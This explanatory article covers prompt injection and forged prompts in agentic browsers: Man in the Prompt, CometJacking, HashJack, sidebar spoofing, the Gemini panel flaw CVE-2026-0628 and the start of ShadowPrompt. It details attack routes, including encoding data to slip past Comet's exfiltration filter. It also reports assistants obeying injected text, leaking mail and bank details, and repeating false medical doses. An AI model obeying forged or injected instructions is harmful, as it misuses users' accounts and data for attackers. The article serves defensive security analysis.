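# Prompt injection through trusted internal channels in agentic browsers and assistants

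## How a browser assistant receives its instructions

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser with an extension, whose AI assistant can read pages and act on sites with the user's logged-in accounts. The user gives instructions in the assistant panel, which is a side panel or chat page next to the open tabs, and the assistant carries them out by reading, clicking and typing. Google, Microsoft, Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic offer one. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that other extensions, and sometimes ordinary websites, could insert text into the channels that carry the user's instructions, and that assistants acted on this text as if the user had typed it.

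Suppose that a user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and types into the panel a request to email a summary of the article to a colleague. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, use almost the same example. From two open-source browsers and seven extensions they worked out roughly this route:

1. The panel passes the typed text to the background script, extension code that runs apart from web pages and holds the extension's main privileges.
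2. The background script builds a query around the text and sends it over the internet to a language model, which in commercial products usually runs on the vendor's servers.
3. The model returns an action, in this case to read the first tab. A content script, extension code that runs inside a web page, supplies the article's text to the background script, which sends it on to the model.
4. The model returns a summary and some further actions: go to the Gmail tab, open a new message, fill in the address and the body, press send. The extension carries them out in the page.

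Gmail's servers cannot distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's own, because the browser attaches the same cookies, which keep the user logged in, to both. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an account by the security company Trail of Bits of attacks on several unnamed products, describes this automatic reuse of cookies as normal for current agentic browsers.

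In commercial products, the chain of instructions often includes a web page run by the vendor. The research company Forever Security, whose findings appear in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), describes the assistant as a "brain" on the vendor's servers and a "body" in the browser. The body can view the screen, open files and take actions, but it accepts commands only from a trusted page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome or perplexity.ai for Comet. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, points out that the Gemini web app has no special abilities in an ordinary tab, but that in Chrome's side panel the browser connects the same app to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone.

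An internal instruction channel is any path inside the product that carries text or commands to the assistant as if they came from the user or the vendor. The table lists the points between the panel and the finished email where someone can insert text or commands. All except the text of web pages are internal instruction channels.

| Point on the path | Intended author | Who else may be able to write there |
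| --- | --- | --- |
| Text box of the panel | The user | An extension that can alter the panel's page; the maker of a link that opens the panel with a prompt already filled in |
| Vendor's page that commands the browser | The vendor | Any script that runs under the vendor's web address, whether it got there through another extension or through a flaw in the site |
| Messages to the background script | The panel | Content scripts; websites and extensions on the assistant's list of permitted senders; code that has taken over the process displaying a page |
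| Button that approves an action | The user | A script that can imitate the click |
| Text of the pages the assistant reads | The site's owner | Anyone who can post on the site, and any extension with access to it |

### The products

Researchers have concentrated on five products, all of which run on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge are assistants that Google and Microsoft added to their existing browsers. Comet, from Perplexity, and Opera Neon are separate browsers whose main feature is the agent. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a 2026 newsletter article, Comet was available on Windows, Mac, Android and iOS by that spring and came preloaded on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones. Claude in Chrome, from Anthropic, is an extension that users add to Chrome. AI Central puts the extension's downloads above seven million, a figure best treated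 as approximate.

OpenAI has discontinued its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as the date the browser would stop working, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Atlas launched on October 21, 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (2025), so it had about nine and a half months, not the 20 months that SC Media reported. It was only ever available on macOS. James Sun, an OpenAI employee, attributed the decision to the difficulty of getting people to change browsers, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. OpenAI's assistant in Chrome is now, like Anthropic's, one extension among whatever others the user has installed.

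### What the browser keeps apart

Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of one host reached over http and https, which counts as two origins. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin cannot read another origin's data. *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of CS 161's university textbook on computer security, gives the example of a hostile site in one tab that cannot read the mail in a Gmail tab next to it.

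A "site" is broader than an origin. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that two subdomains of one company belong to the same site but have different origins. An assistant that accepts commands from all of its vendor's subdomains therefore accepts them from many origins, including any that host forgotten test pages.

The same-origin policy also restricts sending much less than reading. According to W3C, one origin may broadly send information to another but not receive information from it, since a ban on sending would rule out even links between websites. The receiving program therefore has to check what it accepts. The email task crosses origins by design. The assistant takes text from a news site and acts in Gmail, which no script on the news site could do.

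Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a website's page under that site's origin. For example, a shop might copy the search term from a link into its results page. If the term contains code and the shop has not neutralised it, the customer's browser runs the code as part of the shop's page, with access to the customer's session. The same kind of flaw on a page that an assistant accepts as its vendor's would let an attacker send the assistant instructions that appear to come from the vendor.

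Extensions have more power than web pages, within the limits of their permissions. Host permissions name the sites an extension may touch. The declarativeNetRequest permission, common in ad blockers, lets an extension block, redirect or alter network requests. An extension with access to a page can run content scripts there. According to *Content scripts*, a page in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, these scripts run by default in an "isolated world", where they can read and change the page but their variables stay separate from the page's own. The extension can also run a script in the page's main world, alongside the site's code and under the site's origin, so a check that looks only at the origin can't distinguish the script from the site's code.

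An extension is not allowed to command another extension or the core of the browser. Unit 42 treats this boundary as a central part of the browser's security model. But extensions can be allowed to alter web pages, and some assistants take their commands from a web page run by the vendor. An extension with permission to alter that page therefore has some control over the assistant, unless the browser exempts the page from changes by extensions or the assistant checks more than the page's address.

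Messages can also reach an extension from outside. Its externally_connectable setting lists which websites and other extensions may send it messages directly. For example, a vendor might list its own website so that a button there can open the assistant. A page can also post a message that a content script picks up and forwards. The Chrome for Developers example of this method checks that the message came from the same window, but this doesn't identify which script in the window wrote it.

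All of this runs in separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart. A renderer process is a restricted process that displays a web page and runs its code. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes site isolation, under which each renderer process may access only one site's data, so the news article and Gmail sit in different processes. The processes exchange messages through inter-process communication (IPC), and a privileged browser process can inspect these messages. The user's request travels from the panel to the background script through IPC.

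Chromium's engineers have long treated messages from renderer processes as hostile. Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to an operating system's kernel, which has to withstand malformed or malicious requests from the programs it serves. Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #5* advises programmers to assume that all other processes are "already compromised and out to trick you". The assistants that Lee and colleagues examined did not apply this precaution to prompts. Their background scripts treated a message in the right format as the user's request and forwarded it to the model.

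### What reaches the model

A chat model receives its input as one long text in labelled segments, typically "system" for the vendor's standing rules and "user" for the person's requests. The program that assembles the query attaches the labels. In the email task, the background script attaches the "user" label to any text that arrives where the panel's text should. The label shows where the text arrived but doesn't prove who typed it, and the model can't check because it has no access to the keyboard, the panel or the sender's process. If another extension delivers the sentence "email a summary of this article to my colleague", the model's input can be identical to what it would have been had the user typed it.

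Prompt injection means getting an AI system to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Trail of Bits says it happens because language models cannot separate data from instructions, and compares it with XSS, where a web page fails to separate text from code. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a web developer can neutralise the characters that mark the start of code, whereas an instruction to a language model is ordinary prose and has no such characters.

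In the familiar variety, indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* describes a test in which researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment. The user asked Comet only to summarize the page, but the assistant went to the user's email and sent messages from it to an outside server.

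A forged prompt is delivered through an internal instruction channel as the user's own, though the user did not give it. Forever Security calls the technique "Prompt Forcing". Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA*, a French news report, contrasts it with ordinary prompt injection, since the attacker sends the request directly to the agent and does not have to hide it in something the agent might read. A vendor can train a model to disregard commands in web pages, or filter the pages first, but a forged prompt does not arrive as page text. The model may still refuse a plainly harmful request, but most of what an attacker would want resembles what users ask for every day, such as finding a file and sending it to somebody.

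In both cases the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Lee and colleagues apply the term to agentic browsers. In the email task, the user has given the assistant access to Gmail, and the assistant can use that access no matter who wrote the instruction it is following, so an attacker who can supply the instruction doesn't need the user's password.

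### Where the attacker starts

How alarming a flaw is depends a good deal on what the attacker must already have.

A website is the easiest place for an attacker to start, because they only need to publish a page and wait for a user, or the user's assistant, to open it. Scripts on that page have no direct access to an extension's internal messages, and the same-origin policy stops them from reading other sites. To forge a prompt, the attacker needs an opening left by the vendor: a permitted sender that the scripts can imitate or take over, a content script that forwards too much, or a link that fills in the panel's text box.

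Another installed extension starts with far more access. It can already change the pages its permissions cover, and in some cases network traffic too. But the user has to install it first, or the attacker has to take over an extension that people already use, and neither is unusual. *AiFrame*, Zargarov's research for the security company LayerX, describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and shared one hidden operator. Together they had more than 260,000 users, and the Chrome Web Store had marked several as "Featured". Remote servers controlled much of their behaviour, so the operator could change it after the store's review. Unit 42 adds that criminals have hijacked or bought legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to the existing users.

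The third attacker also starts with a web page, but this one exploits a memory error in the browser to take over its own renderer process. As Chromium's *Compromised Renderers* defines it, the attacker can then run native code that is free of the ordinary limits on web scripts but still confined to the restricted process. This lets the attacker forge messages from the assistant's content script. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would typically need a second flaw to escape the process and reach other websites. If an assistant accepts the forged message as a prompt, the attacker can have it visit those websites without a second flaw.

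This starting point requires the most technical skill, but suitable flaws are not rare. Lee and colleagues count, on average, at least one Chrome vulnerability every two months between January 2023 and December 2025 that allowed code execution in a renderer process. Google patches these flaws, but Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers run on Chromium versions weeks or months behind on security fixes.

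## Extensions and links that write into the assistant's prompt

The simplest way to forge a prompt is to put it in the box where the user types, which requires no memory error in the browser or forged message between processes. On a chat website the box is part of the page, so an extension that can change the page can fill it in. Some assistants also accept a prompt from a link, which doesn't require an extension.

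### Man in the Prompt

LayerX, which sells browser security to businesses, calls the extension version of this attack "Man in the Prompt". The company had made the attack public by July 31, 2025, the date of Eshed's *ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to 'Man in the Prompt' Browser Attack*.

A browser represents each open page as a Document Object Model (DOM), which scripts can read and change. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that a chatbot's prompt box is typically part of the DOM. An extension with scripting access to the page can therefore read or alter what the user types there, or enter its own prompt. The chatbot's server then receives what looks like an ordinary request from a logged-in user. LayerX's demonstrations against two services give no sign that either checked whether a person had typed the text.

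LayerX first demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT, using an extension that took queries from a server the researchers controlled. The extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, entered the query, copied the answer to an outside log and deleted the conversation, leaving no trace in the user's chat history. The user only had to install the extension, but the attacker would learn something private only if the user's account gave ChatGPT access to it.

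LayerX's second demonstration targeted the Gemini side panel in Google Workspace, which Google builds into the pages of Gmail, Docs and Meet. Gemini can draw on everything the user can read in Workspace, including email, contacts, meeting summaries and files that colleagues have shared. LayerX found that an extension could enter prompts in the panel even when the panel was closed or the extension had hidden it. The user needed to have the malicious extension and a Workspace account with the Gemini integration, which Google offered to organisations and paying customers.

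An extension that can alter the Gmail page can already read the messages the user opens there. Through Gemini, it could also reach documents elsewhere in the user's account and ask for information compiled from them, such as a list of all the company's customers, without copying the files one by one. In its demonstrations, LayerX only took information and did not have either chatbot click or type on other websites, as an agentic browser can.

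LayerX says that the ChatGPT extension had no permissions, which seems to conflict with its explanation that the attack needs scripting access to the page. This is probably because Chrome extensions can declare the sites where their content scripts run separately from their permissions, so an extension can list no permissions and still have access to ChatGPT. Chrome warns the user at installation that such an extension can read and change data on those sites. LayerX's claim that "any browser extension" can carry out the attack is too broad, since an extension without access to the chat page could not alter it. But the access is easy to obtain and doesn't look suspicious. LayerX warns that security tools that score extensions by their permissions would rate this one as low-risk.

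The main purpose of some extensions is to write into prompt boxes. LayerX names three that it considers apparently legitimate, Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder, which store prompts and insert them into chatbots. A defense in the chat page would have to accept text from these extensions and reject the same kind of text from an attacker's extension.

In SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX says Google decided that the attack was not a software vulnerability. LayerX agreed that it did not call for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and described it as a general weakness because extensions need so few privileges to interact with a chatbot. Since Google saw nothing to patch, the method presumably still works wherever an installed extension can alter a chat page. LayerX says it also tested Copilot,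 Claude and DeepSeek, but it describes demonstrations only for ChatGPT and Gemini, and all of these results are self-reported. It considers companies' internal chatbots the most exposed, because they hold confidential material and often lack defences against a hostile user, but it supports this only with a hypothetical scenario, not a test.

### CometJacking

Search engines have long put the user's query in the address of the results page, so people can bookmark or share a search. LayerX describes a similar feature in Perplexity, where a link can open a conversation with the question already in it.

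In the attack LayerX named CometJacking, the attacker put instructions in a link and sent it by email or placed it on a website. When the user clicked the link, or another page silently redirected the browser to it, Comet treated the instructions as the user's request and its agent started work. That agent might have access to the user's Gmail and calendar.

Comet did not distinguish text the user had typed from text that had arrived in a link, and it did not wait for the user to approve the request. It could have put the text in the prompt box and let the user press send. That would have kept most of the links' convenience and given the user a chance to read the instructions, although people often approve things without reading them.

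The link could also affect where the assistant looked for its answer. Comet normally searched the web, but LayerX found that an unrecognised value in one of the link's settings made the assistant search its memory of the user instead. This memory could include the text of an email the assistant had helped write or the details of an appointment it had made. A safer design would have rejected the unknown value or fallen back on a web search, which involves no private data.

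LayerX demonstrated one link that had the assistant copy messages from the user's connected email account and send them to the researchers' server, and another that did the same with calendar invitations. LayerX says at one point that the assistant copied all messages, but elsewhere it describes the exposed data as material that the assistant had already handled. It also mentions stored passwords as a possible target but does not report obtaining any. The attacks worked only if the user had already connected an email or calendar account to Comet and then opened the link.

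According to LayerX, Perplexity's Comet kept the user's memory separate from the content of web pages and had a filter that blocked attempts to send sensitive data out directly. The attackers' instructions had the assistant convert the data into a standard text encoding before sending it. Anyone can reverse such an encoding, but the converted text no longer looks like an email or a calendar entry, so the filter let it through. Such a filter has to recognise sensitive data in whatever form it leaves, and an assistant that can write and run code can produce many forms. If Perplexity had limited where the assistant could send data, the encoding would have made no difference.

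LayerX reported the flaw on August 27, 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". The reply is somewhat easier to understand if the feature is seen as a search link, which is supposed to submit whatever text it contains. Perplexity later gave TIME a different explanation, which *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) reported on October 7. A spokesperson said that LayerX's report was poorly worded and that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson also said that Perplexity had "later identified the issue independently and patched it" and that nobody had ever exploited it.

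By that account, CometJacking was fixed by early October 2025. The date of about February 2026 that has also circulated probably belongs to another flaw in Comet. Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, showed that a calendar invitation could lead Comet's assistant to leak files from the user's computer, and reported this on October 22, 2025. Perplexity then blocked the assistant's access to local files, and Zenity confirmed on February 13, 2026 that the block worked. CometJacking did not depend on local files, and Perplexity had said it was patched two weeks before Zenity's report.

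The evidence that Perplexity patched CometJacking is the company's own statement. The patch also closed only one way into the assistant, and researchers later reached Comet through the websites whose commands it trusts. LayerX later reported another attack, BioShocking, to several vendors in October 2025. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, but Perplexity closed the report without a fix, according to *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT).

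### HashJack

Another attack that used links, published in November 2025, is easy to confuse with CometJacking. In *HashJack*, a report for the network security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2025) put the attacker's instructions after the # sign in the address of a legitimate website. The browser normally uses this part of the address, called the fragment, to jump to a place on the page. It does not send the fragment to the website, so the site's owner would find nothing unusual in the server's logs. *HashJack attack targets AI browsers and agentic AI systems*, from the security company F5, adds that firewalls in front of the server can't catch the attack for the same reason.

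HashJack required the user to open the link and then ask the assistant a question while on the page. To help the model answer, the browser supplied background about the page, including its full address, which contained the attacker's text in its fragment. Simonovich classes HashJack as indirect prompt injection because the fragment reached the model as background alongside the user's real question. In CometJacking, the text in the link took the place of the user's request, so there was no other question.

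An assistant seldom needs the URL fragment to answer a question about a page, so the vendor can remove it before sending the address to the model. That fix doesn't suit links meant to deliver a request, such as Perplexity's, because removing the text would disable the feature.

The model's input may have distinguished the user's question from the page's address, but Comet obeyed both. In one of Simonovich's tests, on a mock bank site, the user asked whether they were eligible for a loan. Comet sent the customer's name, account number, transactions and contact details to an address the attacker had chosen.

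Simonovich also tested Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, neither of which sent data out by itself. They repeated the attacker's text as their own advice, including false support numbers, invented stock market news and altered doses of medicine. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link from the assistant, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches, making them less likely to lead to the attacker's site. The same prompts had no effect on Claude in Chrome or ChatGPT Atlas, though Simonovich doesn't explain why.

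The three affected vendors reached quite different conclusions about the same behaviour. Simonovich gives these dates, all from 2025:

| Product | Report | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini in Chrome | August 23 | An engineer reproduced the behaviour two days later, but Google did not treat it as a vulnerability. On October 3 it closed a second report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The issue was still unresolved on November 25. |
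| Copilot in Edge | August 20 | Microsoft confirmed the issue on September 12 and reported a fix on October 27. It said it had also dealt with similar variants. |
| Comet | July 30 | Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for Perplexity, closed the case as "Not Applicable" on August 19 and reopened it two days later. Perplexity rated it critical on October 10 and applied the final fix on November 18. |

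Google made its decision about an assistant that could only produce text in Simonovich's tests. A false phone number in the panel is already harmful, but the same text might do more damage in the current version of Gemini in Chrome, which can act on websites. Simonovich tested a version from August 2025, so his results don't show whether it would.

Within a month, two outside teams told Perplexity that a link could carry instructions to its Comet assistant, and both were initially told that this was not a security problem. Bugcrowd dismissed HashJack as "Not Applicable" eight days before LayerX submitted CometJacking, which received the same verdict. On October 10, three days after TIME published Perplexity's statement about CometJacking, Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the HashJack report.

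### False panels

A malicious extension can also exploit the user's trust in the assistant panel without sending the assistant anything. It draws a copy of the panel inside the web page, and the user types into the copy. SquareX, another browser security company, demonstrated this attack in October 2025 and named it AI sidebar spoofing.

The extension passes the user's question to a language model of the attacker's choice and displays the reply. Most of the answers are genuine, according to SquareX's description in SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk*. When the user asks for certain kinds of instructions, the extension changes some of the steps. According to Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing*, the extension also intercepts the queries, so the attacker sees whatever the user types.

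SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* gives three examples, all in Comet. A user who asks how to sell cryptocurrency on the exchange Binance gets a link to a fake login page, and the attacker uses the captured password to empty the account. Another user asks for a file-sharing site, and the fake panel recommends one that belongs to the attacker. By signing in, the user unwittingly gives the site full access to their Gmail and Google Drive. In the third, a user wants to install Homebrew, a common tool for Mac computers. The instructions are correct except for the installation command, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

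Unlike in Man in the Prompt, the forged instructions here go to the user instead of the assistant, and the user can't check where they came from. This is not prompt injection, because the real assistant may never receive a prompt. Limits on the assistant therefore have little effect. OpenAI designed Atlas so that its agent could not run code in the browser or download files, but in the Homebrew example the user runs the command.

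The attack works only if the user installs the extension, mistakes the false panel for the real one and follows its advice. SquareX argues that most people would, because the copy looks and works like the original. Its examples support this only for questions that call for advice. They don't include a task the false panel would have to carry out, such as sending an email, and a panel that failed at ordinary tasks might make the user suspicious.

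SquareX's extension needed permission to store data and host permissions for the pages where it drew the panel. SquareX notes that many popular extensions request both. A website could draw a false panel without an extension, but only on its own pages, while an extension can do it on any site its permissions cover.

SquareX found that the attack also worked in Brave, Edge and Firefox. Atlas came out too late for the main research, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it was also vulnerable in SquareX's early tests. As with LayerX's demonstrations, the results come from a company that sells protection against malicious extensions. SquareX informed Perplexity and OpenAI. SecurityWeek reports no fix from either company and considers this type of problem hard to fix completely, because so much depends on what the user does. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. In the other browsers, an extension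 that can change a page can still draw a panel on it, and the user has to notice that the panel is part of the page, not the browser.

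## An extension inside Chrome's Gemini panel (CVE-2026-0628)

SquareX's extension could only imitate the assistant panel. In 2025 Gal Weizman, then a researcher at Unit 42, found that an extension could run its own code inside the real panel in Chrome. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in January 2026, and Unit 42 published its findings in March. Weizman named the flaw Glic Jack (also written GlicJack), short for "Gemini Live in Chrome hijack".

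### The same web app in a tab and in the panel

Google added Gemini to Chrome in September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). When the user clicks the Gemini icon in the toolbar, Chrome opens a panel with two layers. The outer layer, chrome://glic, is a browser page. It contains a WebView, a component that displays a website inside another page. The WebView loads the Gemini web app from gemini.google.com, which anyone can also open in an ordinary tab.

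In a tab, the app has the same limits as any other website. Chrome asks the user before letting it use the camera or microphone. The app receives a file only when the user picks one to upload, and it can't see other tabs. If an attacker runs code in this page, the code has the same limits, although it can read the conversation and misuse the user's Gemini account.

A browser assistant would work poorly under these limits. Unit 42 explains that it has to see what the user sees on the screen. Chromium's source code includes interface messages for notifying users that they are sharing a tab with Gemini and for inviting them to chat by voice or text. Voice chat requires a microphone. Chrome therefore gives the app extra functions when it loads in the panel.

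Loading the app from a website presumably lets Google change the assistant without releasing a new version of Chrome. But it also means Chrome gives file and camera access to a page fetched over the network, and extensions can alter much of what a browser fetches.

### Why extensions may alter Gemini's traffic

People install extensions largely to change web pages, and ad blockers use the declarativeNetRequest permission to do so whether or not a site agrees. Under an older method, Chrome sent the details of each request to the extension. With declarativeNetRequest, according to the Chromium Blog, the extension registers rules in advance and Chrome applies them to matching requests.

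HTTPS doesn't prevent this. It protects a page from outsiders while the page travels between Google's servers and the browser, but Chrome applies the extension's rules inside the browser.

Chrome treats Gemini in an ordinary tab like any other website. Unit 42 calls it trivial for an extension to insert code into the app there and describes the ability to alter its traffic as intended behaviour. This is consistent with Google's refusal to treat Man in the Prompt as a vulnerability, since the Gemini panel in Gmail is also part of a web page.

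To decide whether an extension's rules should apply to a request, Chrome has to consider what is making the request and where the response will go, as well as the page's address. Dunk (2025) explains in *PSA*, a notice to extension developers, that extensions generally can't act on requests made by other extensions. From Chrome 134, however, an extension's rules would apply when a different extension opened an ordinary web page, for instance through a link on its own new-tab page. The user of an ad blocker would probably expect this, because the result is a web page like any other.

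### The missing check

Unit 42's extension had what the team calls a basic permission set, with access to declarativeNetRequest. In September 2026, The Hacker News also listed the ability to change web pages as a permission for the same general method. Both permissions are common in legitimate extensions, so neither would have seemed very suspicious to the user.

The extension used its rules to alter what Chrome loaded from gemini.google.com. Chrome correctly applied those rules when the app loaded in a tab. It also applied them when the Gemini panel requested the same app, but it should have ignored them there because the response was going into a component of the browser. The Hacker News reports that Weizman gave Chromium's explanation on X: the code that rejects extension rules for protected requests did not cover WebView components, including the one in the Gemini panel.

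As a result, the extension could run JavaScript in the panel as part of the Gemini app. Because the code had the app's origin and ran where Chrome expected the app to be, Chrome gave it the functions meant for Gemini. The extension's own permissions did not cover those functions, so the user could not have learned about them from the usual warning at installation.

NIST's *CVE-2026-0628 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the cause as "insufficient policy enforcement in WebView tag" and calls the panel's page a "privileged page". It classifies the weakness as "Missing Authorization", which covers programs that perform an action without checking whether the requester has permission. Chrome did not check whether the extension was allowed to alter the panel's page. Any later check on the page's address would have passed, because the address was genuine.

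The word "WebView" caused some confusion in the press. TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Pushes Critical Security Update for 3B Users* (2026) describes it as a component that apps use to show web content without opening a browser, which sounds like Android's component of the same name, and mentions users on desktop and Android. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV26-002)* (2026) lists only desktop versions of Chrome, for Windows, Mac and Linux.

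### What the extension could do

Unit 42 demonstrated four abilities in its report to Google. The table compares them with the normal limits on Gemini in a tab.

| Ability | Gemini in an ordinary tab | Unit 42's code in the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and microphone | Chrome asks the user for permission | Started both without asking |
| Local files | The user picks each file to upload | Reached files and directories on the computer |
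| Screenshots | The user has to choose what to share | Captured tabs showing any HTTPS website |
| False content | Appears inside a web page | Appears inside the browser's own panel |

Most websites use HTTPS, so the screenshots could include a bank statement or an open email. Some extensions can already read such pages because users have granted them access to every site, but an extension without access to the bank's website could still obtain a picture of the page through the panel. An ordinary extension also normally can't reach the camera, the microphone or the computer's files without further permission from the user.

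False content in the panel is more convincing than SquareX's imitation because Unit 42's code ran in the real panel, which Chrome had opened. An attacker could ask for a password there, and the user would have no misplaced or badly copied panel to notice. Unit 42 describes this as a phishing attack but does not report testing how many people would believe it.

Unit 42's attack required the user only to install the extension and then open Gemini. A comparison by Forever Security, where Weizman later worked, lists the Chrome attack as needing no clicks, whereas The Hacker News reports a single click after installation. Unit 42 specifies that this click is on the Gemini button. People who use Gemini click that button anyway, so an attacker could wait for them to do it.

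According to Forever Security's comparison, an attacker could also leak the browser profile (the data a browser stores for a user), which Unit 42 does not list, but could not reach browsing history in Chrome. Google reproduced the conditions for the attack, so the discoverer is not the only source of evidence for the flaw. However, the claims about what an attacker could gain come from Unit 42's report and Forever Security's comparison, and Unit 42's parent company sells a browser that it advertises as protection against such extensions.

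### Control of the panel without control of the agent

An attacker could take screenshots of the user's tabs and read their files, but Forever Security's comparison marks control of the AI agent as "No" for Chrome. Unit 42's demonstrations used the browser functions available to the panel's page and did not have Gemini carry out a task for the attacker, such as opening Gmail and sending a message from the user's account.

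An attacker with a screenshot of an inbox could read the messages on the screen but not reply to them. With a file from the computer, they might find a password and log in elsewhere, but they would have to do this themselves. An attacker who controls an agent can have it do such work. However, the attack on Chrome gave access to the camera and microphone, which Forever Security did not obtain in any of the four products to which Weizman later extended the method: Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

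Unit 42's code could call the panel's functions directly, so the attack did not require a language model to follow an instruction. CVE-2026-0628 is therefore not prompt injection in the strict sense, and neither training the model nor filtering web pages would have prevented the attack.

This vulnerability belongs with the forged prompts because Chrome trusted requests from the page Google had assigned to the panel without checking whether Google's code or an extension's code had made them. The Gemini app in the panel is an internal instruction channel through which that page can have the browser open a file or start the camera. Chrome was the confused deputy because it used its legitimate camera access for an extension that had none.

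If a vendor uses the same arrangement to carry prompts or agent actions, an attacker who gets into the trusted page can not only reach the camera and files but also send those prompts or actions.

### The report, the fix and the severity score

Sources disagree by a month on when Google learned of the flaw. Unit 42 says it reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, immediately after discovering it. Google's release note, which members of a security forum copied into the thread *Google Chrome Stable Channel Updates*, credits Weizman with a report on November 23. The Hacker News and TechRepublic repeat the November date. October 23 is the date to use because Unit 42 made the report, though the matching day of the month suggests that one side made a mistake. Google took 75 days to release a fix if the October date is correct, or 44 days if the November date is.

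Google released the fix on January 6, 2026, in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 for Linux and 143.0.7499.192 or .193 for Windows and Mac. It was the only security fix in the update, which Google planned to deliver over the following days and weeks. Users who received it were protected well before Unit 42 described the attack publicly in March. Google paid a bounty of $7,000, according to Forever Security.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Google rated it "High" on its own scale, and NIST has not scored it. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces the full record with CISA's reasoning. CISA judged that the attack was easy to carry out over a network and required no prior privileges on the victim's system, but that a user had to act first, in this case by installing the extension.

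CISA also assumed the highest level of harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Unit 42's demonstrations support the confidentiality rating, since they exposed files and screenshots. They also put false content in the panel, but they did not delete files or disable the computer. If CISA had entered low harm to integrity and none to availability, the standard formula would have given 7.1. CISA also treated the damage as confined to the part of the system that contained the flaw. If it had instead counted the step from an extension to the computer's files as crossing a security boundary, and kept its other entries, the score would have been 9.6. The published 8.8 depends on such choices and is only a rough guide to the danger.

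Nobody has reported a real attack. CISA recorded no exploitation on January 8, two days after the fix and about two months before Unit 42 published the details. In September, The Hacker News still described the findings as demonstrations. A statistical forecast on GCVE's page, dated October 7, 2026, puts the chance of an exploitation attempt within 30 days at about 21 percent, higher than for roughly 97 percent of catalogued flaws. Current versions of Chrome include the fix.

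If Weizman's account of the cause is right, Google only had to exempt the panel's requests from extension rules. Extensions can still alter Gemini in an ordinary tab, as Google intends. The panel has since had at least one other, less serious flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14153* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how a web page could fake part of the browser's interface through the Glic component if the user made certain gestures. Google rated the flaw "Low", and it doesn't affect versions from 150.0.7871.47 onwards.

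Blocking extensions from the panel also doesn't protect it from flaws in the website itself. If gemini.google.com had an XSS flaw that worked in the panel, an attacker's code could arrive in the page sent by Google's servers, and Chrome would have no altered traffic to reject. Unit 42 lists XSS among the older types of flaws that can become more dangerous when a vendor builds an AI panel into a browser, but it did not report finding an XSS flaw in Gemini.

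## A website speaking through a trusted claude.ai subdomain (ShadowPrompt)

Researchers found an XSS flaw that let attackers reach the assistant in Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. In December 2025, Oren Yomtov of Koi, which sells businesses tools for monitoring browser extensions, reported to Anthropic that any website could give the assistant instructions in the user's name. The user only had to open the attacker's page in a browser with Claude in Chrome, without clicking on anything or installing a malicious extension. Koi published the attack in March 2026 under the name ShadowPrompt.

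The attack combined a flaw in Anthropic's extension with one in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Arkose Labs, an outside supplier, made the CAPTCHA and hosted it at an Anthropic address.

### The onboarding message

The extension let Anthropic's website start a demonstration task for new users. A page on the site sent the extension a message marked as an onboarding task, and the extension passed the prompt in that message directly to Claude.

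The website supplied the wording of the demonstration tasks, and Koi describes no limit on what it could contain. Sending an onboarding message therefore had the same effect as typing into the assistant panel and pressing Enter. Because a demonstration needs only a few tasks, Anthropic could have stored their wording in the extension and let the website choose among them by number.

A website can message an extension directly only if the extension's externally_connectable setting lists that site. According to Google's documentation, an entry may contain a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any subdomain. Chrome rejects wildcards that would cover the whole web but accepts one that covers everything under a single company's domain. Anthropic's list of trusted origins included such a wildcard, so the extension accepted onboarding messages from every subdomain of claude.ai.

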